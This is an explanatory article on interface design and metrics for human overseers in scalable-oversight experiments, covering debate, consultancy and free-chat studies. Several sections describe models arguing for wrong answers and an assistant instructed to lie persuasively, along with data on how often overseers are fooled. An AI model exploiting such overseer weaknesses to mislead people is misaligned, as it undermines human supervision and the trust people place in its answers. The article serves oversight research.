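# Interface design for people interacting with models in oversight studies

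## What an overseer's interface controls and how its effects are measured

An oversight study is an experiment on whether people can supervise an AI model that knows more than they do. The participant, called the overseer, gets a question, some form of help from a model and a screen to work on, and must give a final answer that the researchers can mark right or wrong. Researchers who study debate usually call this person a "judge", and those who collect labels on model outputs say "rater". The interface is everything that determines what the overseer sees, what they can do and what the study records about them.

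Companies train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. If those people can't tell a true answer from one that merely sounds true, training rewards answers that sound true, whether or not they are. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term "scalable oversight" for supervision that keeps working after models outperform their supervisors.

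A researcher who doesn't know whether the model is right can't score the overseer. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed using tasks on which the model knows more than the overseers but less than experts. This approach is called sandwiching because the model's ability sits between those of the two groups. In one of Cotra's examples, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without asking a clinician or opening a medical book. Clinicians take part only at the end, when they grade the result.

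Most studies relax this design. Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment, in which participants chatted freely with a model but could not retrain it. An existing test's answer key replaced the experts. Both changes make an experiment much simpler to run, but an answer key limits it to questions with known answers, and leaving the model as it is rules out any oversight method that depends on retraining.

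### Protocols and question sets

An oversight protocol is the set of rules by which models and an overseer exchange information before the overseer makes a judgment. In debate, two models, or two people standing in for them, argue for opposing answers and the overseer picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Each debater gains by exposing the other's false claims, and so may point out a problem that the overseer could not have spotted alone.

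In consultancy, a single adviser argues for a single answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for debate and assigned the adviser's answer at random, so that it was wrong half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person faces one expert who may be lying. The even split also gives the overseer the same starting odds as in a debate, where each of the two answers is equally likely to be the right one.

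In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half the time by design, unlike a model that answers a question in the ordinary way, so an overseer who trusts it completely does no better than chance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason.

In open consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to defend. The term comes from Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), whose proposal includes training the adviser to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any adviser that argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and they consider the free chat used by Bowman and colleagues close to this. They also tested open debate, in which one debater argues for its own preferred answer and its opponent argues for the other.

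Oversight studies often use two question sets. One, MMLU, is a collection of multiple-choice questions, mostly from practice tests for high-school, undergraduate and professional exams. Many require specialised knowledge that a typical participant lacks but a language model has learned in training.

QuALITY is a reading-comprehension dataset with questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Any fluent, college-educated reader can answer them after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, so researchers have to create the overseer's disadvantage themselves. Bowman and colleagues gave the overseer a five-minute limit. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the overseer and let only the debaters read it, which the field calls information asymmetry. They also used only hard questions, which most readers with 45 seconds' access to the story got wrong and all readers with unlimited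 time got right. They cut the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. Guessing therefore scores 50% in their debates but 25% in Bowman and colleagues' chat experiment, so raw scores from the two can't be compared directly.

### One debate on two screens

A protocol doesn't settle what the overseer's screen looks like. Take a debate about a QuALITY story that the overseer can't read.

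Michael and colleagues built an interface with the transcript in the right-hand panel. The left-hand panel lists every quotation the debaters have used, in the order they appear in the story, which helps the overseer see how the passages fit together. The overseer enters a probability for each answer at every turn, and a bar graph shows the score those probabilities would earn if each answer were right. The overseer can then stop or accept a small penalty for another round.

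In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a much plainer interface for what they call static debate. The overseer reads a web page showing the question, the two answers and the transcript of a completed three-round debate, then gives one confidence figure.

The interface can differ while the protocol stays the same. For example, two overseers could read the same debate, word for word, with the same rules of argument and the same evidence, but one would see the quotations laid out in story order and the other would have to reconstruct that order from memory.

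In practice, the interface is harder to separate from the rules. Adding a text box in which the overseer can question the debaters changes both. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues reached 84% accuracy and those in a study of static debate reached about 88%, but the gap can't be attributed to the interfaces because the debaters were people in the first study and GPT-4-Turbo in the second, and the judges and questions also differed.

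Still, the comparison shows what can be varied. An interface determines what the overseer can see, ask, and check, and when they make their judgment. The table also includes the chat screen from Bowman and colleagues.

| | Free chat (Bowman and colleagues) | Live debate (Michael and colleagues) | Static debate (Khan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Question, four answers, chat; the story too for QuALITY | Question, two answers, transcript, quotes in story order, projected score | Question, two answers, finished transcript |
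| Can ask | Anything, with a button that clears the model's memory of the chat | Comments or questions of up to 750 characters a turn | Nothing |
| Can check | The story, for five minutes; for MMLU, only whether the model stays consistent | Quotes that software has matched to the story | Quotes that software has matched to the story |
| When the judgment falls | On submitting, or when the timer runs out | Every turn, until the overseer ends the debate | Once, at the end |

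These rows leave out some small design choices, such as how the question reaches the model. In Bowman and colleagues' chat interface, participants had to type or paste the question in themselves, and they could ask for background facts first. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a similar chat but gave participants a button that sent the original question to the model. The button makes it easier to get the model's verdict before doing any thinking, which could plausibly change how people use the rest of the conversation. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

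### Accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong

The obvious way to compare two interfaces is to count right answers. The trouble is that overall accuracy lumps together two quite different jobs: accepting the model's answer when it's right, and rejecting it when it's wrong. Let *p* be the share of questions that the model gets right. Then

*accuracy = p × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)*

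An overseer who accepts every answer the model gives scores 100% when the model is right and 0% when it's wrong, so the formula reduces to *p*. This is the always-follow baseline, and scoring below it is a poor result because it requires no judgment. In the chat study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 participants worked with GPT-3.5 on questions chosen so that the model's initial answer was right in exactly three cases out of four. Participants got 55% right unaided and 71% after the conversation, still below the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model's initial answer.

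The two halves of the formula also give the two ways of going wrong with a model's help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a fact-checking experiment that compared ten displays, measure both:

- Over-reliance is doing worse with the model's help than without it on items where the model is wrong.
- Under-reliance is answering wrongly on items where the model is right.

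Under-reliance is a plain error rate on the items the model judged correctly, so it counts every mistake, including accidental clicks. Over-reliance has to be measured against people who worked on the same items without the model, because questions that the model gets wrong tend to be hard for people as well. In the study by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters scored 71.3% on the sentences that the model had judged correctly and 61.5% on those it had misjudged. Comparing assisted raters' accuracy on the misjudged sentences with the unaided average across all sentences would have made the assisted raters look over-reliant merely because the misjudged sentences were harder.

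In an invented example, interface A displays the model's answer prominently, along with a fluent argument for it, while interface B makes the overseer work through evidence on both sides. The figures below are also invented, but the arithmetic is correct.

| | Interface A | Interface B | Always follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model is right | 95% | 82% | 100% |
| Accuracy when the model is wrong | 20% | 50% | 0% |
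| Overall, model right 75% of the time | 76.25% | 74% | 75% |
| Overall, model right 50% of the time | 57.5% | 66% | 50% |

If unaided overseers would score 50% on every kind of question, the same as guessing between two answers, then Interface A produces only 5% under-reliance but heavy over-reliance, since its users' accuracy falls from 50% to 20% when the model is wrong. Interface B produces 18% under-reliance and no over-reliance.

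Which interface is better depends on how often the model is right, even if the screens and the people stay the same. With a model that is right three times in four, A is better by a little over two points, and it is the only one of the two that beats always following the model. With a model that is right half the time, B is better by 8.5 points. Switching from B to A gains 13 points on questions where the model is right and loses 30 points on questions where it's wrong, so A is better only if right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than 30 to 13, which means the model has to be right more than about 70% of the time.

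The share of wrong model answers can therefore determine which interface performs better, so two careful studies could compare the same pair of interfaces and report opposite results. Researchers very often choose that share. Consultancy fixes it at half, and Recchia and colleagues fixed it at a quarter. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, where Gemini Pro 1.5 chose which answer to argue for, the model chose the right answer on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Selecting items also changes the share. The model of Jain and colleagues was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of those where its confidence was low.

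A similar reversal appears in real data, although it is between protocols and the overseers are language models. On questions with a source text, Kenton and colleagues found higher overall accuracy under open consultancy than under open debate. But when the model had chosen the wrong answer, overseers caught the error far more often in debate. The model rarely chose wrong on these questions, so catching more errors didn't make up for the extra doubt that debate cast on right answers.

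A better model makes the baseline of accepting every answer harder to beat. An overseer beats it only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time and the overseer catches half of its errors, the overseer must reject less than about 2.6% of its right answers to beat the baseline. Interface A, at 91.25% accuracy, and Interface B, at 80.4%, would both fall short of the 95% that comes from accepting every answer.

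Always agreeing with the model is still not a good oversight method, because an overseer who never catches an error provides no check. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this, since it counts every mistake equally. Kenton and colleagues suggest that noticing when the stronger model is wrong may matter most if the overseer's judgments will be used as training feedback. On that view, the 20% and the 50% in the example matter more than any of the totals, and B is the better screen at every value of *p*.

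The formula has limited use because the example holds the two conditional accuracies fixed while *p* changes, and in practice they change too. Kenton and colleagues found that overseers were less accurate when the model argued for a wrong answer it had chosen itself than when it argued for one the researchers had assigned. They suspect that the questions a model gets wrong by itself are harder than average, whereas random assignment ignores difficulty. If so, reweighting the results of an ordinary consultancy study to match a more accurate model will overstate the overseers' accuracy.

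The label "model wrong" can also mislead. Recchia and colleagues recorded the model's answer to each question before the experiment and sorted the results by whether that answer was correct. They then read the 72 conversations in which a participant had ended up right although the recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the correct answer during the chat and hadn't plainly contradicted itself afterwards. Those participants were counted as having seen through an error, although they had agreed with the model. Jain and colleagues note a related weakness in their own split, which is based on the model's final verdict. That verdict can be wrong even when the search results are good.

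### Measuring changes in confidence

Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the overseer was. Suppose an overseer gives a wrong answer a 60% chance of being right, then raises that to 90% after talking to the model. The overseer was wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the conversation made the overseer's judgment worse.

The log-odds shift measures how much an overseer's confidence in an answer changes. It is the natural logarithm of the later odds minus that of the earlier odds, where the odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability. If the probability an overseer gives to a wrong answer rises from 60% to 90%, the odds rise from 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 to 0.9/0.1 = 9, and their logarithms rise from about 0.41 to about 2.20. The overseer has therefore shifted by about 1.79 toward the wrong answer.

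The same change in probability produces a larger shift near certainty. Going from 90% to 99% is a shift of about 2.40, larger than going from 60% to 90%, because the odds rise from 9 to 99. At 100% the odds are infinite and the shift can't be calculated. Recchia and colleagues therefore treated any probability above 99% as 99% and any below 1% as 1%, which caps the largest possible shift at about 9.2. The answer form can also cap the shift. Khan and colleagues accepted only confidences between 5% and 95%, so no overseer could have shifted by more than about 5.9.

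Average shifts in log-odds are easier to interpret when converted to probabilities. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants shifted toward the model's recorded answer by an average of 1.51 log-odds when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who initially gave that answer a 50% chance of being correct would end at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. Participants therefore moved further toward right answers than wrong ones, but wrong answers still swayed them considerably.

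The Brier score measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth. For each question, the error is the difference between the stated probability that an answer is right and the truth, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it's wrong. An overseer who gives a wrong answer 60% has a squared error of 0.36, compared with 0.81 at 90%. The score is the average squared error over all questions, and lower is better. Readers need to know which scale a study uses to interpret its scores, because some researchers add up the squared errors for both answers of a two-answer question, which doubles the score. Always saying 50% then earns 0.5 instead of 0.25.

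An interface can look better by accuracy and worse by Brier score. Recchia and colleagues had half their participants read model-written arguments for both answers before the chat began. This group was right more often when the model's recorded answer was wrong, yet it had the worse Brier score, 0.376 against 0.329. The arithmetic of *p* is again the likely reason. The group moved toward the model's answer by 1.07 in log-odds, against 1.60 for the other participants. Three quarters of those answers were right, so the group's caution probably worsened its score on the right answers more than it improved its score on the wrong ones.

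## Free chat with the model

The simplest interface for an oversight study is an ordinary chat window, where the overseer and the model exchange messages with no rules about what either should say. Bowman and colleagues used it as a deliberately trivial baseline for more elaborate protocols. It worked well enough that other researchers went back to the transcripts to find out why, and their explanation is less encouraging than the original one.

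### The chat screen, part by part

The screen has two panes, one for the conversation and one for the question, its four answer options and a five-step confidence scale: 25% (a pure guess), 42%, 60%, 80% and certainty. Overseers were told to take the scale seriously because a confident wrong answer counted as much worse than an uncertain one. That gave them a reason to keep checking after the first plausible reply, though not a strong one, since their pay of at least $20 an hour didn't depend on getting answers right.

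Overseers have to enter the question themselves, so they can leave part of it out. One of the paper's randomly chosen conversations is about a deed that stops later owners from dividing land into lots smaller than two acres. The participant pasted in the scenario without the answer options. The model called the rule a "restrictive covenant", which wasn't one of the options, so the participant had to work out which option came closest. If the model had seen the options, it could have picked one and argued for it.

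The reset button wipes the conversation from the model's memory but leaves it on the overseer's screen. Bowman and colleagues noticed that the model rarely contradicted itself, so an early mistake shaped everything it said afterwards. After a reset, the overseer can repeat a question and compare the new reply with the old one, which can't have influenced it.

For QuALITY, the software puts the whole story in the first message of the conversation, so the model has the full text and the overseer can scroll through it. The five-minute timer starts when the task opens, and when it runs out, the software submits whichever option the overseer has selected. This encourages overseers to select a provisional answer early and spend the remaining time on direct questions about the plot, because they have little time to ask the same question in several ways.

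After each submission, the screen shows the correct answer, so overseers find out at once whether a new way of questioning the model worked. Bowman and colleagues wanted to encourage people to try many approaches, and accepted that this feature departs from sandwiching, since a real overseer has no answer key. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the 100 questions, and three of the eight people whose results they analysed didn't improve at all.

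### Results with a 52-billion-parameter model

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through the data-labelling company Surge AI, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. Any benefit from practice would therefore raise the unassisted scores and make the model look less useful than it was. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from 2022 that Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Current models have far surpassed it.

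Bowman and colleagues left out one participant from each task, so the published results cover only four people per task. Without the model, the excluded MMLU participant scored 84%, against an average of 57% for the other four, and the excluded QuALITY participant scored 89%, against 49%. Both did better alone than the model did in any condition, so they didn't fit the sandwiching design. Bowman and colleagues thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading. They concede that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

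| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 57.2% | 6 | 48.6% | 17 |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 6 | 59.2% | 7 |
| Best model condition | 65.6% | 16 | 66.9% | 17 |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 12 | 76.8% | 7 |
| Combined vote of four people chatting | 78.0% | 18 | 86.0% | 11 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | – | 93.5% | – |

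In the best model-only condition, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a second model trained on human preferences picked the version to base the answer on. For MMLU, the prompt also included five example questions with their answers. People who chatted with the model still beat this by about ten points on both tasks. The MMLU result is more striking, because people alone and the model asked directly both scored 57.2%, while together they scored 75.4%.

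Conversations averaged 10.9 turns and 2.0 resets for MMLU questions, and 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets for QuALITY questions. The timer probably accounts for much of the difference.

Access to the model also made people much more confident. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. On QuALITY, people's confidence without the model was about ten points below their accuracy, and the model's help nearly closed that gap. On MMLU, people went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

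The calibration error in the table measures this more finely. For each of the five steps on the scale, Bowman and colleagues took the gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, then averaged the five gaps. Chatting with the model cut the error from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled it from 6 to 12 on MMLU, probably because QuALITY overseers could look up the model's claims in the story, whereas MMLU overseers had little to judge them by except how convincing the model sounded.

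Combining several people's answers made the overconfidence worse. The combined vote multiplies the probabilities that the four people give to each option and picks the option with the highest product. If two people each give an option 80% and spread the rest evenly, its combined probability is 98% after the products are rescaled to add up to 100%. That jump would make sense if the two had independent evidence, but these overseers had all been questioning the same model, so a false claim that convinced one could easily convince the others. The combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

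### How participants questioned the model

The overseers kept notes on what worked. On MMLU, they came to trust the model on facts but not on long chains of reasoning, and especially not on arithmetic. One found that it could do calculus but not sums, as was true of many models of the time. They asked it to go step by step. They also found that it readily accepted corrections, which helped when the overseer was right but did harm when the overseer had misunderstood something.

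Several of them asked for definitions and specific facts first and raised the actual question only at the end. One explained that this avoided being "primed into believing false answers". After the first reply and a reset, for example, the participant with the deed question asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment, and only then which of these a restriction on lot size would be. The model's answer was a negative covenant. After another reset, the participant pasted in the full scenario with all four options, got the same reply and chose the right answer.

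On QuALITY, the most reliable approach was to ask the model for a quotation and search for it in the story. Even when the model paraphrased, its answer often contained a distinctive word the overseer could search for. Some overseers built facts they had already confirmed into their questions, for example asking why a character was not at the party instead of whether he was there. Questions of interpretation worked poorly because the model tended to make things up.

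Another MMLU strategy made fuller use of the reset button. The overseer turns each answer option into a statement and asks the model whether it is true or false, with a reset after every reply. For the deed question this means four separate conversations:

1. The restriction is an easement: true or false?
2. The restriction is an affirmative covenant: true or false?
3. The restriction is a covenant for quiet enjoyment: true or false?
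4. The restriction is a negative covenant: true or false?

Without the resets, a model that had just labeled the first statement true would tend to label the rest false for consistency, so the later replies would only repeat the first. Resetting lets the replies contradict each other. If the model labels only the fourth statement true, its answers are at least consistent. If it labels two true, or none, at least one reply is wrong and the overseer knows to keep asking. One participant added that a true-or-false question kept the model from "inventing plausible context to sell the answer".

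A clean result, in which the model calls exactly one of the four statements true, can come from guesswork alone. If the model knows nothing about the subject and randomly calls each statement true one time in four, the chance of a clean result is 4 × ¼ × (¾)³, or about 42%. Going through all four statements a second time helps a great deal, since the chance that guesswork singles out the same option both times is only about 4%. But repetition doesn't protect against a falsehood the model has learned, because the model will probably repeat it after every reset.

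Bowman and colleagues include a conversation that seems to have gone wrong in just this way. The question was which style of leadership got the most work out of participants in an experiment that Kurt Lewin and two colleagues published in 1939. The overseer began with a general question and a reset, then asked whether it was true that laissez-faire leadership produced the most work. The model replied that this was false and that the democratic group had been the most productive. After another reset, the overseer asked the same about authoritarian leadership. The model replied that this was also false and again credited leaders who involved their followers. The overseer chose "democratic" without testing the two remaining options.

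The inconsistency between the two replies was a warning sign. In the first, laissez-faire groups did the least work and authoritarian groups came in the middle, while in the second, authoritarian leadership was the least effective. But the same leadership style came first in both, and the overseer only needed to know which one that was. Bowman and colleagues present the conversation as an example of someone accepting a confident and plausible falsehood. Textbook accounts of the experiment usually report that the authoritarian groups did the most work.

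### Whether the questioning helped

Longer conversations went with less accurate answers, whereas the opposite might be expected if skilled questioning had produced the gains. Recchia and colleagues analysed 399 of the experiment's MMLU conversations in an appendix to the extended version of their paper. Overseers who ended up right had sent an average of 4.52 messages, and those who ended up wrong had sent 5.60. People who sent more than one message were less likely to be right than people who sent one or none, and people who used the reset button were less likely to be right than people who never did. In the conference version, Recchia and colleagues add that accuracy was highest when the overseer sent no messages.

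Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. At that rate, someone with a 75% chance of being correct would have about a 68% chance after five extra messages. In a second dataset, which Bowman and colleagues had collected with a stronger model, the odds were 15% lower per message. On QuALITY, conversation length made no detectable difference in either dataset.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many MMLU overseers answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Someone who does this can beat both the unaided human and the model without being good at spotting the model's mistakes. It also explains why the QuALITY results differed, since nobody can already know the answer to a question about a story they haven't read.

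A rough calculation shows what score people could reach by following the rule. Suppose that an unaided person either knows an MMLU answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57.2%, they must know about 43% of the answers and guess a quarter of the other 57% correctly. If they keep the answers they know and accept the model's answer to everything else, and the model is right 57.2% of the time on those questions too, they would score 43% + (57.2% of 57%), or about 75.6%. The overseers in the experiment scored 75.4%.

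The match is partly luck, because people half-know many things and the model probably did worse than usual on the questions people couldn't answer. Still, overseers could have reached the MMLU score without any skill at judging the model, so the score alone is no evidence of that skill. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, nearly five points below people's actual score. With only four people, that gap is too small to prove anything, but it makes it more plausible that the looking-up QuALITY overseers described improved their score.

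The difficulty of the questions could explain the link between long conversations and wrong answers. People ask the model more when a question is hard, and they are also more likely to get a hard question wrong, however much they ask. Someone who resets the model has usually become suspicious of it, and suspicion is more common on hard questions. The reanalysis pools all the conversations without adjusting for difficulty, so it can't show that extra questioning lowered accuracy. Some of the long conversations may well have prevented wrong answers.

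The two explanations are compatible, though. If people who know the answer barely use the model, short conversations will mostly be about questions they found easy. All four people in each group answered the same questions, so comparing long and short conversations about the same question could help a little to separate the two explanations. A better experiment would randomize the number of messages. Another option is to use questions that hardly anyone knows the answer to, as Recchia and colleagues did in their own chat experiment, where overseers were less accurate than the model alone.

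### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

Accepting the model's answer on everything you don't know is reasonable only if you would notice when the model was unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, for up to five minutes each, in an interface that looked like an ordinary messaging app. After each conversation, they answered the question again.

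The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. Within each group it agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge it just by whether it shared their views. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. The researchers warned people in the instructions that the "advisor" might not always be correct.

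The first two experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and psychology undergraduates. The screen showed the correct answer after every conversation in the first experiment (123 participants), as in the study by Bowman and colleagues, but never in the second (128 participants). In both, the final question was one the participant had been unsure about. The third experiment, with 420 undergraduates, randomly assigned whether people saw the correct answers, left out the assistant that was right half the time, and used a much harder test. Its final question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk them out of a correct answer. Only about half of the 420 had conversations, and the last two columns show their results.

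| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Unsure, answers revealed | Unsure, answers hidden | Confident and right, answers revealed | Confident and right, answers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

*Share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation.*

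When people saw the correct answers, they relied less on an assistant that had been wrong, but without those answers, the assistant's record made no detectable difference (the gap between 38% and 48% in the last column could easily be chance). An assistant that had argued for four falsehoods in a row persuaded people as often as one that had told the truth four times.

Some of this switching would happen by chance. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with no idea of the answer would switch half the time and someone who is certain never would. On that assumption, chance would produce about 40% switching on the final question of the first experiment, so the 61% in the table is less striking than it looks. On the questions people were confident about, the chance rate is under 3%, yet nearly half of the participants in the bottom right-hand cell gave up a correct answer they had been sure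 of.

After seeing the answers, participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but most of them still took its advice afterwards. They also couldn't tell whether it had made honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them, which an overseer of an untrustworthy model would want to know. They rated the two explanations about equally likely.

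The third experiment also directly tested the chat interface. Half of the participants saw only a one-line message in which the assistant stated which answer it claimed was correct. In the final round, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who chatted, so conversation made falsehoods much more persuasive. Conversation also helped people tell truth from falsehood, at least on questions they felt sure about. In the earlier rounds, among participants who never saw the correct answers, the assistant in chats won over 81% of those it disagreed with when it told the truth and 48% when it didn't. With the one-line message, the truth had no such advantage (25% against 32%).

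People therefore caught some of the falsehoods in conversation, but this didn't make them warier of the assistant afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

Trust also did not need time to build. In a fourth experiment, with GPT-5 and adults recruited online, people who disagreed with the assistant in the first conversation adopted its view 83% of the time, compared with 50% when the adviser was another participant.

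In the chat study by Bowman and colleagues, overseers saw the correct answer after each of their 100 questions, so their 75.4% accuracy on MMLU may well be higher than people would reach without this feedback. They improved only slightly between the first and second halves, which suggests that they learned little from the answers. But participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues had already become less willing to follow the always-wrong assistant by their fourth conversation. If the MMLU overseers learned how far to trust the model within their first ten questions, comparing the two halves would show almost none of that learning.

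The two situations differ considerably, and some of the differences favour Bowman and colleagues. Their model was meant to help, while Jones and colleagues instructed theirs to persuade people and allowed it to lie. Bowman and colleagues' overseers also had long conversations and a reset button. In the first of the newer experiments, conversations averaged a little over a minute, and the model's memory carried across all five, so participants couldn't get a fresh reply to compare with an earlier one. The undergraduates also had no financial incentive to answer correctly. More questioning might have helped them, but there is little sign of this in the data. Longer conversations went with slightly less switching in the second experiment and made no difference in the third and fourth.

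Bowman and colleagues planned to avoid the problem in later work by letting overseers practise on a different task and then hiding the correct answers during the real one. Overseers would then have to apply what they had learned about the model to a different kind of question, where its strengths and weaknesses may differ.

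## Structured turns and opposing arguments

In a free chat, only the overseer can contradict the model. An overseer who doubts a claim has to think of a probing question, put it to the same model that made the claim, and judge the reply without help. A structured exchange adds a second adviser, who takes on part of this work by arguing for the other answer. It also sets rules for who may write, when and how much. Without these rules, an overseer could find or miss the right answer for reasons unrelated to the arguments.

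### The rules of an exchange

In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the overseer goes first, reading the question and entering a probability for each answer before anyone argues. This gives the researchers a baseline for measuring change and lets them check whether overseers could have guessed the answer beforehand. In 91% of the debates, the overseer started between 45% and 55%, so they had almost no basis for choosing an answer except the debate itself.

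Both debaters then write an opening statement at the same time, without seeing each other's. If one of them went first, the other could write a reply instead of a case, and the first debater would have to wait a round to respond. After the openings, the overseer, debater A and debater B take turns in that order. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) kept every round simultaneous because earlier work by several of the same researchers suggested that judges can favor whoever speaks second. With simultaneous rounds, however, every rebuttal arrives a round late, and nobody can answer what either side writes in the last round.

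The overseer still has to read one statement before the other, and may favour an answer because of its position on the page. Carro and colleagues therefore made a second copy of each debate with the two sides swapped, which turned 100 debates into 200 transcripts. In an invented example, people pick the right answer 75% of the time when its defender comes first and 55% when its defender comes second. Always putting the correct side first would give an accuracy of 75%, while using both orders equally would give 65%. Swapping corrects only the average, because each overseer still reads the debate in one order and may be swayed by it.

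The time debaters take to write is a less obvious leak. People defending the wrong answer often take longer, so an overseer who saw each statement as it arrived could work out from the delay who was lying. The software used by Michael and colleagues withholds both statements until both debaters have submitted.

Length limits stop a debater from winning by writing more. In the same study, each debater gets 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that software has checked against the story. A lone consultant gets double both limits, so the overseer has the same amount to read per round under either protocol. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words, mainly to keep people's attention, and gave each debater three turns, so a full debate is at most 600 words.

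Letting the overseer interject also has drawbacks. Michael and colleagues let overseers write in every round, to ask a question, explain how they read the evidence or tell one side what it still has to prove. The debaters also see the overseer's current probabilities, so a losing debater can try a different approach. In the debates of Carro and colleagues, the overseer reads a finished transcript and can't write anything. This takes less work and allows many people to judge exactly the same debate, but any doubt that neither debater anticipated stays unanswered.

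Someone also has to end the exchange, because in an unlimited debate the debaters would eventually quote the entire story, and the overseer would no longer be at a disadvantage. Michael and colleagues let the overseer decide when to stop, but penalize delay. The overseer's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability they finally assign to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. An overseer who assigns the right answer 80% scores about −0.32 before any deduction for extra rounds. Another round is then worthwhile only if it can be expected to raise that probability to about 83%. Above roughly 97%, another round cannot improve the score, because even complete certainty would add less than 0.05.

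Letting overseers decide when to end a debate works well if they know how confident they should be, but many didn't. Among people who ended a human debate at least 95% confident, only 88% were right, so some of them must have stopped when another round would have been worthwhile. Michael and colleagues reviewed all the debates that ended in a wrong judgment (24, going by their percentages). In six, the overseer had stopped after a single round, before either side could refute anything. In two others, the overseer had changed their mind and ended the debate immediately, so the new reasoning was never tested. Michael and colleagues suggest making overseers wait at least one more round in both situations. Carro and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the number of rounds at three, but this makes people read just as much when the question is easy.

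### Human debaters and GPT-4

The first experiments with opposing arguments found no benefit. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, and later that year a sequel that reported the same result for two turns. Both used questions from QuALITY. Carro and colleagues describe them as short debates without full access to the information. A single turn gives neither side a chance to expose the other's lies, and two turns allow one reply. The overseers in the later study who stopped after one round were in much the same position.

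Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Overseers could ask questions and decide how many rounds a debate ran, and only the debaters could read the story. The 19 participants, all employees of New York University, served as both debaters and overseers. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six were members of the research team. Overseers reached 84% accuracy with human debaters and 74% with human consultants. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

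They also ran both protocols with GPT-4, in its 2023 version, in place of the human debaters and consultants. The advantage of debate disappeared.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Overseer accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
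| Share of quoted material that repeated earlier quotes | 3% | 2% | 35% | 26% |

Debate got worse because GPT-4 debaters revealed less of the story than human debaters did. The overseer can't see the story, so the most useful thing an honest debater can do is quote the passage that the opponent would rather leave out. GPT-4 debaters produced about a third as much new quoted text per round as human debaters, and over a whole debate they revealed roughly 480 characters of the story, compared with 980 for humans. The overseer had already seen more than a third of what they quoted. Overseers often found it hard to get them to quote anything new, and gave them 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with the opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

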